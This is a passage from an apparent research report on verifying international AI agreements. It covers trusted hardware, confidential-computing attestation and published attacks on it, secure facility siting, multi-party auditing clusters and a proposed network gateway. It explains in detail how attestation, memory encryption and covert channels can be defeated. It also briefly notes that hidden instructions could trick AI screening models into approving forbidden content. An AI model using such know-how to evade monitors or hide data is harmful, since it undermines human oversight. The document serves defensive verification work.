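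Scher and Thiergart describe today's open processors as "far less performant" than leading AI hardware. Dorschel and colleagues designed their Ibex layouts to run at 50 million cycles per second. If Ibex did one calculation per cycle, Rubin would be a billion times faster. The comparison is harsh because Ibex is a small controller that was not meant for AI. Publishing a design does not slow a chip down, so an open accelerator could in principle be as fast as a secret one. But some company or government would have to pay for a leading design and then give it to its rivals.

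The two states could make the chips together on an older manufacturing line, with engineers from both sides present at each step. This would protect the factory stage, which an open design does not. The engineers would have to watch the doping as closely as the wiring, because changes to the doping are so hard to find afterwards. Older chips also have larger features, which are easier to photograph. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly suggests that the parties all use the same simple, open-source design for the devices that would collect data in AI data centers, and perhaps develop it jointly. According to the paper, full scanning and disclosure would probably be harder for the chips that analyze the data.

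Google's first AI chip, made on a 28-nanometer process in the mid-2010s, could do about 92 trillion calculations per second on 8-bit numbers. Rubin's figure is more than 500 times higher, although it counts simpler calculations, so the real gap is smaller. At one five-hundredth of the speed, repeating one hour of work by 1,000 Rubin chips would take 500,000 chip-hours, or 50 hours for a facility with 10,000 of the older chips. That might be tolerable for small samples, but repeating a whole training run of several months would take far too long. The estimate also assumes that the older chips have enough memory and can reproduce the newer chips' results, which is itself a difficult problem.

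**Destructive testing.** The parties could buy ordinary accelerators, take some of them apart and use the rest. This does not slow the chips. If the maker supplies the layout and the microscope can detect a change, the test shows whether the dismantled chips match the layout, but the chips that go into service remain unexamined. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* warns that a foundry with enough to gain could put a trojan into only part of a batch. If it altered 10 chips in 1,000 and the inspectors destroyed 50 at random, they would miss all ten about 60 percent of the time. Destructive testing therefore works better against changes to a whole product line than against a few altered chips in one delivery.

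**Hardened programmable chips.** A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a grid of general-purpose circuits that the buyer configures after delivery. Nobody at the factory knows which part of the grid will do which job, so a saboteur has trouble aiming a trojan at, for example, the part that compares hashes. The two sides could load a circuit that both had examined, and arrange it differently on each chip. A hardened version would add controls on who handles the chip during manufacture and delivery, and protection against later tampering. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir 2026) reports that AMD is building protection against physical attacks into the back of the silicon, apparently for chips of this kind. This would make finished chips harder to attack, but buyers would still have to trust AMD and its foundry.

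They would also depend on the software that turns a circuit design into settings for the chip, which normally comes from the manufacturer. The Russian engineers who studied the American CIVET device objected to its commercial compilers for the same reason. An FPGA also runs a large model much more slowly than an accelerator of the same generation, because its adjustable wiring takes up space and delays signals.

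The slower chips are better suited to small jobs, such as hashing files, comparing results or controlling a gate. Scher and Thiergart note that a separate processor for such tasks can be far slower than the AI chip it supervises. They estimate that adding one to existing hardware, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, would take one to three years, while developing new AI chips with stronger security and replacing most of the old ones would take two to five. They also think several layers of standard security might be enough even if the AI hardware itself is insecure. The parties would then try to contain the fast chips and would have to trust only the devices around them.

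### How a chip vouches for its software

The manufacturers already sell a different solution, confidential computing, which runs code in a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE can keep a cloud company from seeing what its customer computes.

Gloria Z describes chips that each hold a different secret key, which the manufacturer fixes in the chip at the factory. When the chip starts, it hashes each piece of software as it loads and adds the hash to a record that reveals any later change. The chip also encrypts the data it sends to its memory, using a key that no software can read.

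A customer who wants evidence sends the chip a random number. The chip combines this number with its recorded hash of the software and signs the result with an attestation key, which its built-in secret key has certified. The customer uses the manufacturer's certificates to check that the signature came from a genuine chip. The customer also checks that the random number is the one just sent, because otherwise someone could be replaying an old statement, and that the hash matches the code the customer approved. Only then should the customer release the key that unlocks the secret data. An AI accelerator has its own signing procedure and exchanges encrypted data with the main processor.

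In a neutral data center, both sides could read the checking program, compute its hash and withhold their secrets until the chips had signed a statement that they had loaded that program. This would need no new hardware. But *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, stresses that attestation proves which code a machine loaded, not that the code is correct. If the inspectors overlook a flaw in the program, the chips will still sign for the flawed program.

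The attestation may also come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could let a customer verify a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw is more serious for a distant cloud than for a building where inspectors can trace each cable.

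One machine can run several protected areas, a gap that matters more in the prover's own data center. Gloria Z points out that an operator could show the verifier an approved program in one area while running something else in another. She considers a data center with 10,000 accelerators, each doing 10¹⁵ calculations per second. By her rough calculation, secretly using 1 percent of that capacity, or 10¹⁷ calculations per second, would be enough to reach 10²⁴ calculations, the strict limit in one proposed treaty, in about 100 days.

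### Why everything depends on the manufacturer

The signature can be trusted only because the manufacturer certifies that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Anyone who obtains such a key, or can certify a new one, can sign a statement about any software without owning the chip. Only a handful of companies can certify keys, and the three that Gloria Z names, AMD, Intel and Nvidia, are all American. China would have to believe that the United States government could not coerce or infiltrate any of them. If the facility used Chinese chips, the United States would have the same worry about their makers.

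The parties could require signatures that depend on several companies, so that no single company could forge them. They could also use a *physically unclonable function*, a circuit that derives the chip's identity from tiny random manufacturing differences. The manufacturer would then not have to choose or store the key. But both sides would still have to trust the circuit that reads these differences, which could itself contain a trojan.

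It would help if outsiders could study how the protections work, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, which tries to reconstruct Nvidia's system from the outside, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Gloria Z thinks most of the security flaws in confidential computing are fixable with enough work, but considers reliance on manufacturers for keys the biggest open question.

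### Cheap attacks on expensive chips

Even an honest manufacturer cannot guarantee that the keys stay secret. Most of a server's memory is on modules outside the processor. Researchers have repeatedly attacked the connection between the processor and these modules using an *interposer*, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket.

In 2025, researchers published two such attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, on an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD responded to Battering RAM by saying that their products are not meant to resist attacks that require physical access.

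In October 2025, a team that included the WireTap researchers extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Their attack, TEE.fail, used equipment that cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). They extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines. With these keys they could also run AI work on Nvidia chips without Nvidia's protection while the attestation still looked valid. Schneier says the attack takes three minutes, although the attacker must also control the machine's operating system.

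*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to one design choice. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way. Someone who watches long enough can therefore work out what some of the encrypted values mean without breaking the encryption. Changing this would require new hardware.

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), says the new research does not change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no countermeasures for the same reason, according to its notice *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). This is defensible for their usual customers, cloud companies, which lock and guard their buildings. AMD has responded to some related attacks. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes a startup check for one kind of memory manipulation, and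 the attestation now includes the result.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that interferes with memory traffic, whereas TEE.fail only observed it. The attack uses a device that can be installed in minutes and whose parts cost $159. The device blocks selected updates to the memory, so the processor reads old data as if they were new. Encryption does not prevent this, because the old data still decrypt correctly. On Intel machines, the team could make their own program pass as a trusted one, with a valid attestation. Under Intel's default settings, they could also read another customer's protected memory and then restore the original data, so the victim saw no sign of the attack. They told Intel and AMD about the flaw before publishing it.

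Locking the servers away would not stop attacks that use only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way to extract the secret from which an older generation of AMD server chips derives its signing keys, using only software. *Mior* (2026) presents another software attack on AMD's protection, which can forge valid attestations. *SKYFALL* describes a third, which reads data from protected areas on AMD chips. All three attacks require privileged control of the machine's software. A dishonest cloud company could get that control easily, but it would be harder to get in a facility where both sides have approved all the software and watch each other install it.

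*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centers are better protected, and a jointly guarded building should give an attacker few chances to open a server alone. But De Meulemeester and colleagues list supply-chain tampering among the ways to plant their interposer, so an attacker might fit it before the server arrives. An attacker might also extract a chip's key before delivery and leave nothing for inspectors to find.

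The technology is weakest in the prover's own data center, where it would be expected to produce the commitments. The prover, the party suspected of cheating, owns the servers, can take its time opening them, and can practice on identical machines first. A network tap has limits too, but it does not depend on a secret inside a chip that the prover controls.

### What has worked between friendlier parties

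Confidential computing already works well for organizations that mostly trust one another. The demonstration by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic used such methods, and Harack says they could be applied at scale today. He thinks they are probably good enough for work of low to medium sensitivity, such as checks on commercial models, but not for state secrets.

Google DeepMind ran a similar test on a Gemini Flash Lite model with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced it on August 27, 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Previously, either the evaluators had to let the company handle their questions or the company had to hand over its model. The pilot ran the model on the questions inside a protected area in Google's cloud. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and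 Google could not see the questions.

This is close to what a neutral data center would do, but the arrangement required a lot of trust. Google owned both the model and the cloud it ran on, so the evaluators had to assume that Google would not attack its own servers to read their questions. That was reasonable, because a scandal would have hurt Google far more than seeing a few test questions would have helped it. A state that could steal a rival's best model, or hide a forbidden one, would have a much stronger motive, and no court above it could punish a breach of contract.

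Gloria Z similarly distinguishes dishonest operators from hostile states. Confidential computing is meant to stop an operator who wants to cut corners commercially. A hostile state may have a large intelligence service, influence over the manufacturers, and access to the hardware long before anyone uses it. The companies that make and sell the technology have little reason to spend money on resisting a state, because few of their customers need that protection. So commercial progress will probably improve the software and remove many ordinary bugs without solving the problem of keys and hardware.

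The success of the two pilots is good evidence that the procedure works, and a neutral facility could copy much of it. But nobody reported that an intelligence service had tried to break into either pilot, so their success is hardly evidence that the chips would withstand such an attack.

Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes combining the chips' signed statements with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can check, so that the evidence covers a whole data center. An attacker would then have to reach the server unseen as well as defeat the chip. Aarne says much of the technology exists in separate pieces, but states cannot base an agreement on it until precise standards define what each part has to prove.

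## Where could the facility stand, and how could it be built without hidden devices?

Cameras and guards protect a server only if nobody has already hidden a device in the walls or altered the server during delivery. Much of that risk depends on where the facility is, because the state that controls the land usually also controls the roads, the power supply and the local builders. The parties could put the facility in a third country, in rooms on the prover's premises, or in sealed containers that the prover can move.

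### Three possible sites

| Site | Who could seize it? | Who could most easily tamper with it? | Must secrets leave the prover's territory? | How many sites need guarding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third country | The host, or a state that attacked it | Local builders and suppliers, or a party that had recruited them | Yes, in encrypted form | One or a few |
| Prover's premises | The prover | The prover, through the building; the verifier, through its own equipment | No | Perhaps one per data center |
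| Sealed containers | The prover, who already holds them | The prover, in private | No | One per container, in places the verifier does not know |

Harack and colleagues think a third country might be one of the best places for the facility. A host can decide which people and equipment reach the site and listen for signals coming out. The verifier would fear for its secret tests and the honesty of the results if the prover were the host, and the prover would fear for its models if the verifier were. A neutral host has the same powers but less reason to misuse them, although either side might bribe or threaten it.

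The parties could guard the site themselves, as states guard their embassies, but the host could still take it by force, so each party might want the right to wipe the memory devices. Harack and colleagues doubt that hosting would give a country much political power, especially if there were several facilities in different countries. No host could then win concessions by threatening to close its facility, and a second site could recheck a disputed result.

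Cankaya favors small rooms inside the prover's data centers. A room might need only three racks of computers, so the parties could guard it much more strictly than a whole data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes an arrangement that would suit such a room. The verifier supplies, guards and operates the computers in an inner room. People trusted by the prover control an outer room around it, where they block radio signals and check what the staff take out. The paper concedes that bribery could defeat this arrangement, but the prover already accepts that risk in its own data centers.

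Using many rooms raises the chance that at least one will leak. Suppose the prover has 50 data centers with one room each, and each room has a 1 percent chance per year of an undetected leak. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. One shared facility with equally good protection would have a 1 percent chance, but a leak there could expose data from all 50 sites. Cankaya also considers using fewer, shared rooms, which would require a secure way to carry data out of the data centers. He leaves open which arrangement the authorities would accept.

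Harack and colleagues suggest containers mainly for military computing, where a state may not want to reveal the location of its chips. Engineers from both sides would inspect the hardware and close it inside a standard shipping container, which the prover could then take anywhere. Sensors inside would keep reporting that nobody had opened it. If the reports stopped for too long, the prover would have to return the container for inspection. It would also have to return the container for each repair, unless it could do without the broken part.

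Even the sensors could endanger the prover. A verifier might set off several electromagnetic pulses or small earthquakes, note when the sensors registered each one, and calculate the container's position from the timing. Harack and colleagues call the whole idea highly speculative. It also fits badly with an air gap, because the verifier's confidence depends on a steady stream of signals from inside.

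A facility that only runs checks has little need to be hidden, so containers might be more useful for building it than for concealing it. The parties could fit out and inspect the racks elsewhere, then deliver them in closed containers to a guarded site. The choice between a room on the prover's premises and a site in a third country depends on whose secrets are more sensitive. If the model is military and the tests are routine, the prover has much more to lose, which favors its premises. If the tests are also highly secret, a third country divides the risk more fairly.

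### The American embassy in Moscow

The United States has tried to put up a secure building with a rival's labor and materials. In 1953, staff of the U.S. Embassy in Moscow moved into a former apartment building that the Soviets had renovated, according to the embassy's *About the Embassy*. Security staff found a listening device in a brick at the embassy in the 1960s, according to the National Museum of American Diplomacy's *Bugged Brick from U.S. Embassy Moscow*. An existing building would also be a risky choice for a verification data center. Harack and colleagues note that checking every inch of one might cancel some of the savings from not having to build.

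The Americans then decided to build a new embassy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) recounts that they used Soviet workers and accepted concrete sections that the Soviets had cast elsewhere without American supervision. Construction began in 1979. American intelligence agencies thought they could neutralize any listening devices they found. Inspectors eventually discovered devices where steel beams met, reinforcing bars that served as transmitters, and a power source buried in a wall. The workers had also put loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete to confuse scanners and metal detectors.

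The small devices may also have been a distraction. Unnamed intelligence sources told the Los Angeles Times that the pillars, walls and floors themselves worked as huge listening devices (*Tiny U.S. Embassy ‘Bugs’ Called Decoys for Big Ones*).

The Soviets took more care when building their own embassy in Washington. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they allowed only concrete poured on site, inspected all materials and stopped work when they had questions. About 30 Soviet overseers watched about 100 American workers, or roughly one for every three. In Moscow, 20 to 30 Americans watched more than 800 Soviet workers, at best one for every 27. The Soviet plans also labeled rooms as "office space," while the American plans showed the builders which rooms would be sensitive.

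The Americans stopped work in August 1985, when the building was 65 percent complete. Gertz, in *Soviets' elaborate bug network makes embassy 'listening device'*, cited officials who said that removing some of the devices would permanently damage the support structure. President Reagan decided to tear the building down after several studies found that it could never be safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Decides to Raze Bugged Moscow Offices*. The newspaper's *The Great Gaffe* put the total cost at $300 million to $500 million. Congress was reluctant to pay, and Hyde (1990), the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, complained that it had again put off a decision on a request for $270 million.

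In the end, the Americans demolished only the upper part. They replaced it with four new floors and a penthouse for secret work, and used the old lower floors for public business. The contractors needed top secret clearance, and armed American guards escorted the materials from Finland. The embassy opened in May 2000, nearly 15 years after work had stopped, and cost more than $370 million in total.

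In December 1991, Vadim Bakatin, the head of the KGB, offered a cheaper remedy by giving the American ambassador, Robert Strauss, the plans of the listening system. Strauss replied that people would assume Bakatin had held back a quarter of the devices. Bakatin may have been sincere, but nobody could check that the plans were complete.

A verification data center would have some advantages over the Moscow embassy. Both sides could watch construction from the first day, and a room for three racks needs much less concrete than an eight-story building. But both sides would have a reason to hide something, and electronics have become much smaller since 1985. The $370 million spent in Moscow might be affordable, since a large AI data center costs billions of dollars, but an AI agreement could not wait 15 years for its checks to begin.

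### Keeping the building clean from the start

The Soviet rules in Washington are a good starting point. Engineers from both sides could watch workers pour the concrete, and could cut open randomly chosen steel bars before the builders closed the walls. Both parties would have to approve the plans, so they could not keep them vague, but they could build several identical rooms and draw lots afterward to decide which would hold the computers. An attacker would then have to hide devices in every room or risk missing the one chosen.

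Cables are easiest to inspect if they run in the open rather than inside walls. Cankaya prefers simple optical parts for the connections that both sides must trust. A fiber splitter, for example, can be little more than glass strands fused together, with no electronics that could hide a malicious function. If the splitters are easy to replace, an inspector can demand one at any moment and take it to a laboratory.

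Power and cooling equipment is more complicated because battery systems and pumps often have their own electronic controllers, stand close to the computers and need regular servicing. Harack and colleagues advise treating all hardware near the computers as a possible means of attack. They cite evidence that measuring an AI chip's power use 1,000 times per second can reveal data even when the chip uses confidential computing. An altered power supply would be well placed to take such measurements. Cankaya lists secure power supply and secure installation of each side's computers among the questions he has not answered.

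Installers should work in mixed teams, so that neither side handles the equipment alone. Cankaya suggests the prover might also require inspectors of diverse backgrounds who watch one another, which would make it harder to corrupt a whole team. Having one overseer for every three workers would not be expensive in a room with three racks, though it would be on a large building site.

For deliveries, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes gates that both sides monitor. According to the paper, ordinary fences and cameras would probably be enough, and states could have the system ready in less than two years. However, the system is mainly meant to prevent chip theft, and a gate cannot reveal what someone did to a chip before it arrived. The parties would have to track the chips from the factory and be able to recognize each one. Harack and colleagues mention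 the simple method of sticking glitter on the hardware and photographing it, so that anyone who replaced the marked part would have to reproduce the random pattern.

### What random testing can find

Even a perfectly guarded delivery may contain chips that someone altered at the factory. Fully inspecting an advanced chip makes it unusable, so each side could pick some of the delivered chips at random and take them apart in its own laboratory.

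Suppose 10,000 chips arrive, 100 of them altered, and one side tests 300 at random. Each pick has about a 99 percent chance of being clean, so the chance that all 300 are clean is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 percent. The test therefore finds at least one altered chip about 95 percent of the time. The size of the delivery hardly matters. Cankaya's calculations show that 300 picks from a million chips would work about as well if 1 percent were altered. At $30,000 per chip, the price *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses for Nvidia's H100, the sample would cost $9 million, or $18 million if each side took its own.

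If only one of the 10,000 chips is altered, the same test has only a 3 percent chance of finding it. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the inspectors would have to destroy 9,500 chips, worth $285 million, and would have 500 left to use.

These figures assume that the laboratory recognizes every altered chip it opens. If it recognizes only half of them, the 95 percent falls to about 78 percent and the 3 percent to 1.5 percent. Inspection is also slow, since a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests stripping many copies at once, each to a different layer, and scanning them together. But if only a few chips in the delivery were altered, the laboratory might strip one of them to the wrong layer and miss the change.

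How much a single altered chip matters depends on what the attacker wants. A prover that wants to falsify a particular rerun needs the altered chip to run it. If the facility assigns jobs to chips at random, a single altered chip will rarely get that rerun, so the prover would have to alter many chips, and random testing would probably find some of them.

A verifier that wants to steal secrets may need only one hidden device. Harack and colleagues give the example of a single modified device inside a group of AI chips, which could let an outsider access large amounts of unencrypted data. They consider it infeasible to guard against this by inspecting finished chips. The prover therefore has to assume that at least one chip in the building is compromised, and the parties have to limit what that chip can do. They could divide the chips into small groups with no cables between them, so that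 a compromised chip could access only its own group's data, and they could try to block every path it might use to send that data out.

The parties can be much stricter with the few simple devices that control those paths. They could order 20 copies of each, choose one by lot to use, and destroy the other 19 in testing. If the tests never missed an alteration, a saboteur would have at most a 5 percent chance of success.

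An attacker could also tamper with replacement chips. The parties would have to destroy 19 chips from a delivery of 20 to have a 95 percent chance of finding a single altered one. They could more safely buy the spares with the original chips, before anyone knows which chips will go into service, and keep them in a store that both sides guard.

### A joint inspection facility

Destroying samples gives only indirect evidence about the equipment that goes into service. Harack and colleagues propose examining that equipment in a separate building, which they call a hardware verification facility. Both sides would secure the building, and their engineers would work there at the same time, so neither side would have a final chance to alter a server in private. Afterward, the two sides could seal the server and escort it to the data center together.

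This would be most useful for equipment whose parts people can see or X-ray, such as servers, network devices and power supplies. An engineer could find a memory interposer this way, for example. The facility would be less useful for finding changes inside an advanced chip, and Harack and colleagues know of no way even to prove that two such chips are identical.

They also describe a way for the parties to take turns testing the device, if the tests are quick and cheap. A random number generator based on radioactive decay would determine the order of the tests, and neither side would know which test was last. If the parties alternate and testing has a 10 percent chance of ending after each turn, a party that alters the device faces a 90 percent chance that the other side will test it afterward. This deters tampering only if the other side's tests can detect the change.

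The inspection facility would also need protection against hidden devices and dishonest test machines, but it would be easier to secure than the data center. No models or secret tests would enter it, so either side could take a suspicious machine home and dismantle it. But the engineers would see how their rivals search for tampering. A state with a secret detection method probably won't use it in front of its rivals, so each side will still want to take random samples home.

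## Can computers trusted by different parties check one another?

If nobody can show that an advanced chip is trustworthy, each of the two states could bring its own computers to the facility and run the same check on them. The states would accept a result only if both sets of computers produced it. Cankaya wants researchers to prioritize this approach over trying to build a processor that rivals could both trust.

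His "auditing environment" is a room with three small clusters of computers. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. The clusters come from different supply chains and run different software. All three receive the same data and perform the same check, and a verdict leaves the room only if their results match.

The verifier can trust a "pass" because the verifier's own cluster had to produce it. The prover can be confident that the message contains no stolen data because the prover's own cluster produced exactly the same message. Neither side has to trust the other's chips to compute correctly.

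The message has to be short and have only one correct form, such as "pass" followed by the hash of the checked item. If the clusters explained their verdicts in sentences, honest clusters would choose different words, and a dishonest one could hide data in its wording.

### Why two out of three is not enough

Aircraft, railways and spacecraft already use several computers that compare their results, mostly to catch breakdowns. In *SAFER PATH*, Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation tested the method against hardware trojans. They put 30 copies of a simple processor on one programmable chip, in ten banks of three. A small voting circuit between the processors and the memory let a request through if at least two of the three processors in a bank made it. If all three made different requests, the circuit blocked them and reset the processors.

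When the team made one processor misbehave, the other two outvoted it and the program continued correctly. When they altered two processors in the same way, the false request went through. Voting did not slow the program, and the trusted circuitry used less than half as much of the chip's logic as a single processor. But all 30 processors were identical, so the experiment tested the voting but not whether processors from different makers would share a trojan.

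A majority rule would be dangerous in a neutral data center. The prover controls its own cluster, so it could get a false "pass" out of the room by corrupting only the third party's cluster. The verifier could send out secrets the same way. Cankaya's design requires all the clusters to agree, so no party can be outvoted.

The drawback of requiring the clusters to agree is that any one of them can block a verdict. A cheating prover could program its cluster to answer "pass" every time, so that a "fail" verdict would never be released. The disagreement would still start an investigation, and the third party's result would help investigators decide which cluster to examine first. Two clusters would be enough to give each side a veto. The third makes disputes easier to settle, but it also adds another machine that holds the prover's secrets.

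### How the verdict leaves the room

The only parts both sides would have to trust are simple ones with no logic inside. The most important are the fiber splitters, whose fused glass an inspector can examine under a microscope. Splitters at the entrance to the room send the same signal to every cluster, and those at the exit let each party check what the other's equipment is sending.

When the verifier's cluster sends out a verdict, a splitter first sends the prover a copy to compare with its own cluster's result. The message then enters the prover's filter, a repeater that turns the light into electrical bits and uses a new laser to send the same bits onward. Data hidden in the color, brightness or phase of the original light therefore doesn't get through. A second splitter, beyond the repeater, sends a copy back to the verifier's cluster.

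The cluster could use that copy to detect whether the prover had changed the verdict, but it could report the change only through the prover's repeater. Cankaya raises a similar problem for network taps and leaves open what kind of alarm channel could withstand a hostile state.

One answer might be for the cluster to sign every verdict. The verifier's staff outside would then notice an altered message, and they could treat a missing one as an alarm. The parties would need a signature method that allows only one valid signature per message, because otherwise the cluster could hide data in which signature it sends.

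The entrance is less settled, because the working paper leaves open who should own the device that sends data into the first splitter. A dishonest owner might send a signal so faint that one cluster reads a 1 where another reads a 0. For the prover's records, this would cause a failed check but not a false "pass," because each cluster hashes what it received and compares the hash with the earlier commitment. Programs need a different safeguard, which could be a small device in each cluster that checks that both parties have signed a program before the cluster runs it.

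### How a small computer can direct a powerful one

The scheme assumes that each party has computers it can trust. Cankaya treats a chip as untrusted unless the party relying on it made it domestically. A country might be able to make its own small processor, but few can make a chip that runs a large AI model at a useful speed.

He therefore divides the work within each cluster. A small trusted device, the *instructor*, handles the steps that security depends on. A fast commercial machine, the *executor*, does the heavy calculation, and its owner does not have to trust it.

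Suppose the prover states that an approved model gave answer A to question Q. The instructor receives the model, Q and A, but sends only the model and Q to the executor. The executor runs the model and returns its result, which the instructor compares with A. The instructor withholds A because a trojan in the executor could otherwise send it back without running anything. Without A, the only practical way to produce a match is to do the calculation.

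This fails if the prover can secretly pass the answer to the executor. The prover supplies the settings for the rerun, and if its intelligence service had also planted a trojan in the executor, the prover could hide the answer in an unused part of those settings. The instructor should therefore forward only the settings that the rerun needs, in a fixed format. The answer is less likely to be hidden in the question, because the network tap normally commits to the question before the answer exists.

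The comparison also works only when there is a claimed result to check against, as there is for a rerun. There is none when the executor judges whether a conversation shows a forbidden use. The instructor is too simple to judge this itself, so it has to accept the executor's verdict. It could mix in test conversations whose correct verdicts it already has, which would expose an executor that approved every conversation. These tests would still miss a trojan that reacted only to a secret phrase in the prover's data. For this part of the check, the verifier would be safer using its own country's accelerators, even if they were slower.

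*Architectural Support for Containment-based Security* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes TrustGuard, a design in which the trusted part is a small device called the Sentry, placed between an untrusted computer and all its outside connections. The computer's processor runs a program and sends the Sentry a record of each instruction. The Sentry repeats the arithmetic and uses cryptographic codes to check that nobody has altered the data in memory. It holds back each output until every step that produced it has passed these checks.

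Checking is easier than running the program, because the processor has already worked out the order of the steps and fetched the data. The Sentry can therefore check several instructions at once and run at a lower speed. In simulations, a Sentry running at half the processor's clock speed slowed the system by about 15 percent. The team built a prototype on a programmable chip using 3,543 lines of code, compared with 15,450 for an open-source processor of the fast, complex kind that the Sentry is meant to check. Engineers have some hope of proving mathematically that a design this small does what they intended.

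TrustGuard protected a single-core processor. Zhang and colleagues thought that giving every core of a larger processor its own Sentry would require an infeasible amount of communication between them. An AI accelerator has thousands of arithmetic units, so a device that repeated all its work would have to be another accelerator. TrustGuard supports the idea that a simple device can control what leaves a complicated one, but it does not show how a simple device could check AI calculations. It also relies on a single Sentry that everyone trusts, which rival states would not have.

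A computer that returns a correct result can still store or transmit the secrets it processes. Beaumont and colleagues tried to limit this by moving a program from one bank of processors to another while it ran. In a test with an encryption key, no processor had access to more than 32 bits of the key at any one time, but the switching made the program about 2.3 times slower. A large AI model already has to be split across many chips, but the facility would still have to keep the chips from combining their parts and sending them out.

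### The Secure Gateway Device

The same principle could protect the equipment that records traffic in the prover's data center. Cankaya and colleagues call their version of the network tap a Secure Gateway Device. It would hash the traffic and also remove places where messages could be hidden.

Each packet has a header with details such as port numbers, which direct the packet to the right program. Many of these details are arbitrary, so a data center that can choose from about 28,000 port numbers can convey almost 15 bits with each new connection. The gateway would replace such numbers with random ones and keep a table so that replies still reached the right program.

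If one side chose the random numbers alone, it could hide messages in them, so the two sides would choose them together. The prover's device and the verifier's device each pick a number and commit to it with a hash. Both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. If the prover picked 0110 and the verifier 1010, the result would be 1100. As long as one side picked at random, the other cannot control the result. Both sides can use splitters to confirm that the gateway used the agreed number. The side whose device reveals its number last could still fake a breakdown to avoid a result it didn't want, so the parties would have to count breakdowns.

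The gateway would also hold packets briefly and release them on a fixed schedule. A processor the verifier trusts would compute the hashes. The prover would check a copy of the hashes and re-send them with its own equipment, and a second copy would go back to the verifier's processor, as in the auditing room.

A hash can reveal the data it covers if it covers too little. AI models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a typical model has a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered one token in a standard template, the verifier could hash every possible token in advance and look up which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could recover meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many packets together.

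The prover would also have to store the traffic behind the hashes. By one estimate, this would be up to 1,260 petabytes a year for a data center with 100,000 AI chips. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center, and compression or more efficient packaging would greatly reduce that expense.

Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues wrote a Python simulation that handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 billion. Work on the gateway's individual parts is further along. Stock exchanges already use programmable chips to record their traffic, and another research team turned a network switch into a device that cleans packet headers at 100 billion bits per second. A treaty would probably require the header cleaning to run on a programmable chip with fixed logic and no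 software. Cankaya says this version does not exist yet.

According to the paper, a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Even a working gateway would leave a large gap, because a prover could hide data in the small numerical differences between runs of the same model. The auditing room is less developed and exists only in a working draft, whose author asks readers to find mistakes.

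### Flaws that the clusters share

Comparing clusters exposes an error that one of them makes, but not an error that they all make. In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues tried to prevent different versions of a program from sharing weaknesses. They ran the versions on the same input and watched for differences in behavior. The versions were meant to differ enough that an attack on one would fail on another. For example, if two versions keep their data at different memory addresses, an attack that depends on a fixed address cannot work on both.

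This method does not require keeping the differences secret, which is useful in a building whose plans both sides have. But it protects only against the kinds of attack its designers anticipated. *N-Variant Systems* covers attacks that use fixed addresses and attacks that run code the intruder has inserted. The method would not help if every version correctly followed a flawed rule. For example, if the agreed test for forbidden use overlooks some kind of weapons research, three uncompromised clusters will all report "pass."

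Hardware from different companies can still share a flaw. Zhang and colleagues point to Rowhammer, an attack in which repeatedly accessing one part of a computer's memory corrupts data in neighboring parts. It worked on memory from three major manufacturers, so three clusters that each bought from a different one could all have been vulnerable.

The prover can also reach every cluster, because its data goes to all of them. A crafted file might exploit a bug in the software that reassembles the traffic. If the clusters shared that software, the prover could take over all three with one file. If AI models do the screening, instructions hidden in a conversation might trick all of them into approving it.

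Suppose a cheating prover has a 10 percent chance of taking over the verifier's cluster and the same chance of taking over the third party's. If the risks are independent, it has a 1 percent chance of taking over both. If there is also a 5 percent chance that a single flaw opens both clusters, the prover's chance of success rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6 percent. Most of that risk comes from the shared flaw, so adding a fourth cluster with the same flaw would hardly help.

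The parties can reduce the danger by having separate teams write the software and by using small instructors of very different design. Finding three independent kinds of accelerator is harder, since TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. The parties can also repeat old checks with new software, because the prover has to keep its records. A prover that exploits a flaw today therefore risks being caught later, if someone fixes the flaw and reruns the check.

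That threat does little to deter theft. The verifier's cluster has legitimate access to the prover's secrets, so it can obtain them without defeating the other clusters. It only needs a way to send them out, perhaps by radio or through the power supply. It could also withhold a verdict, which is the one signal that no comparison can block.

### Sending secrets by failing

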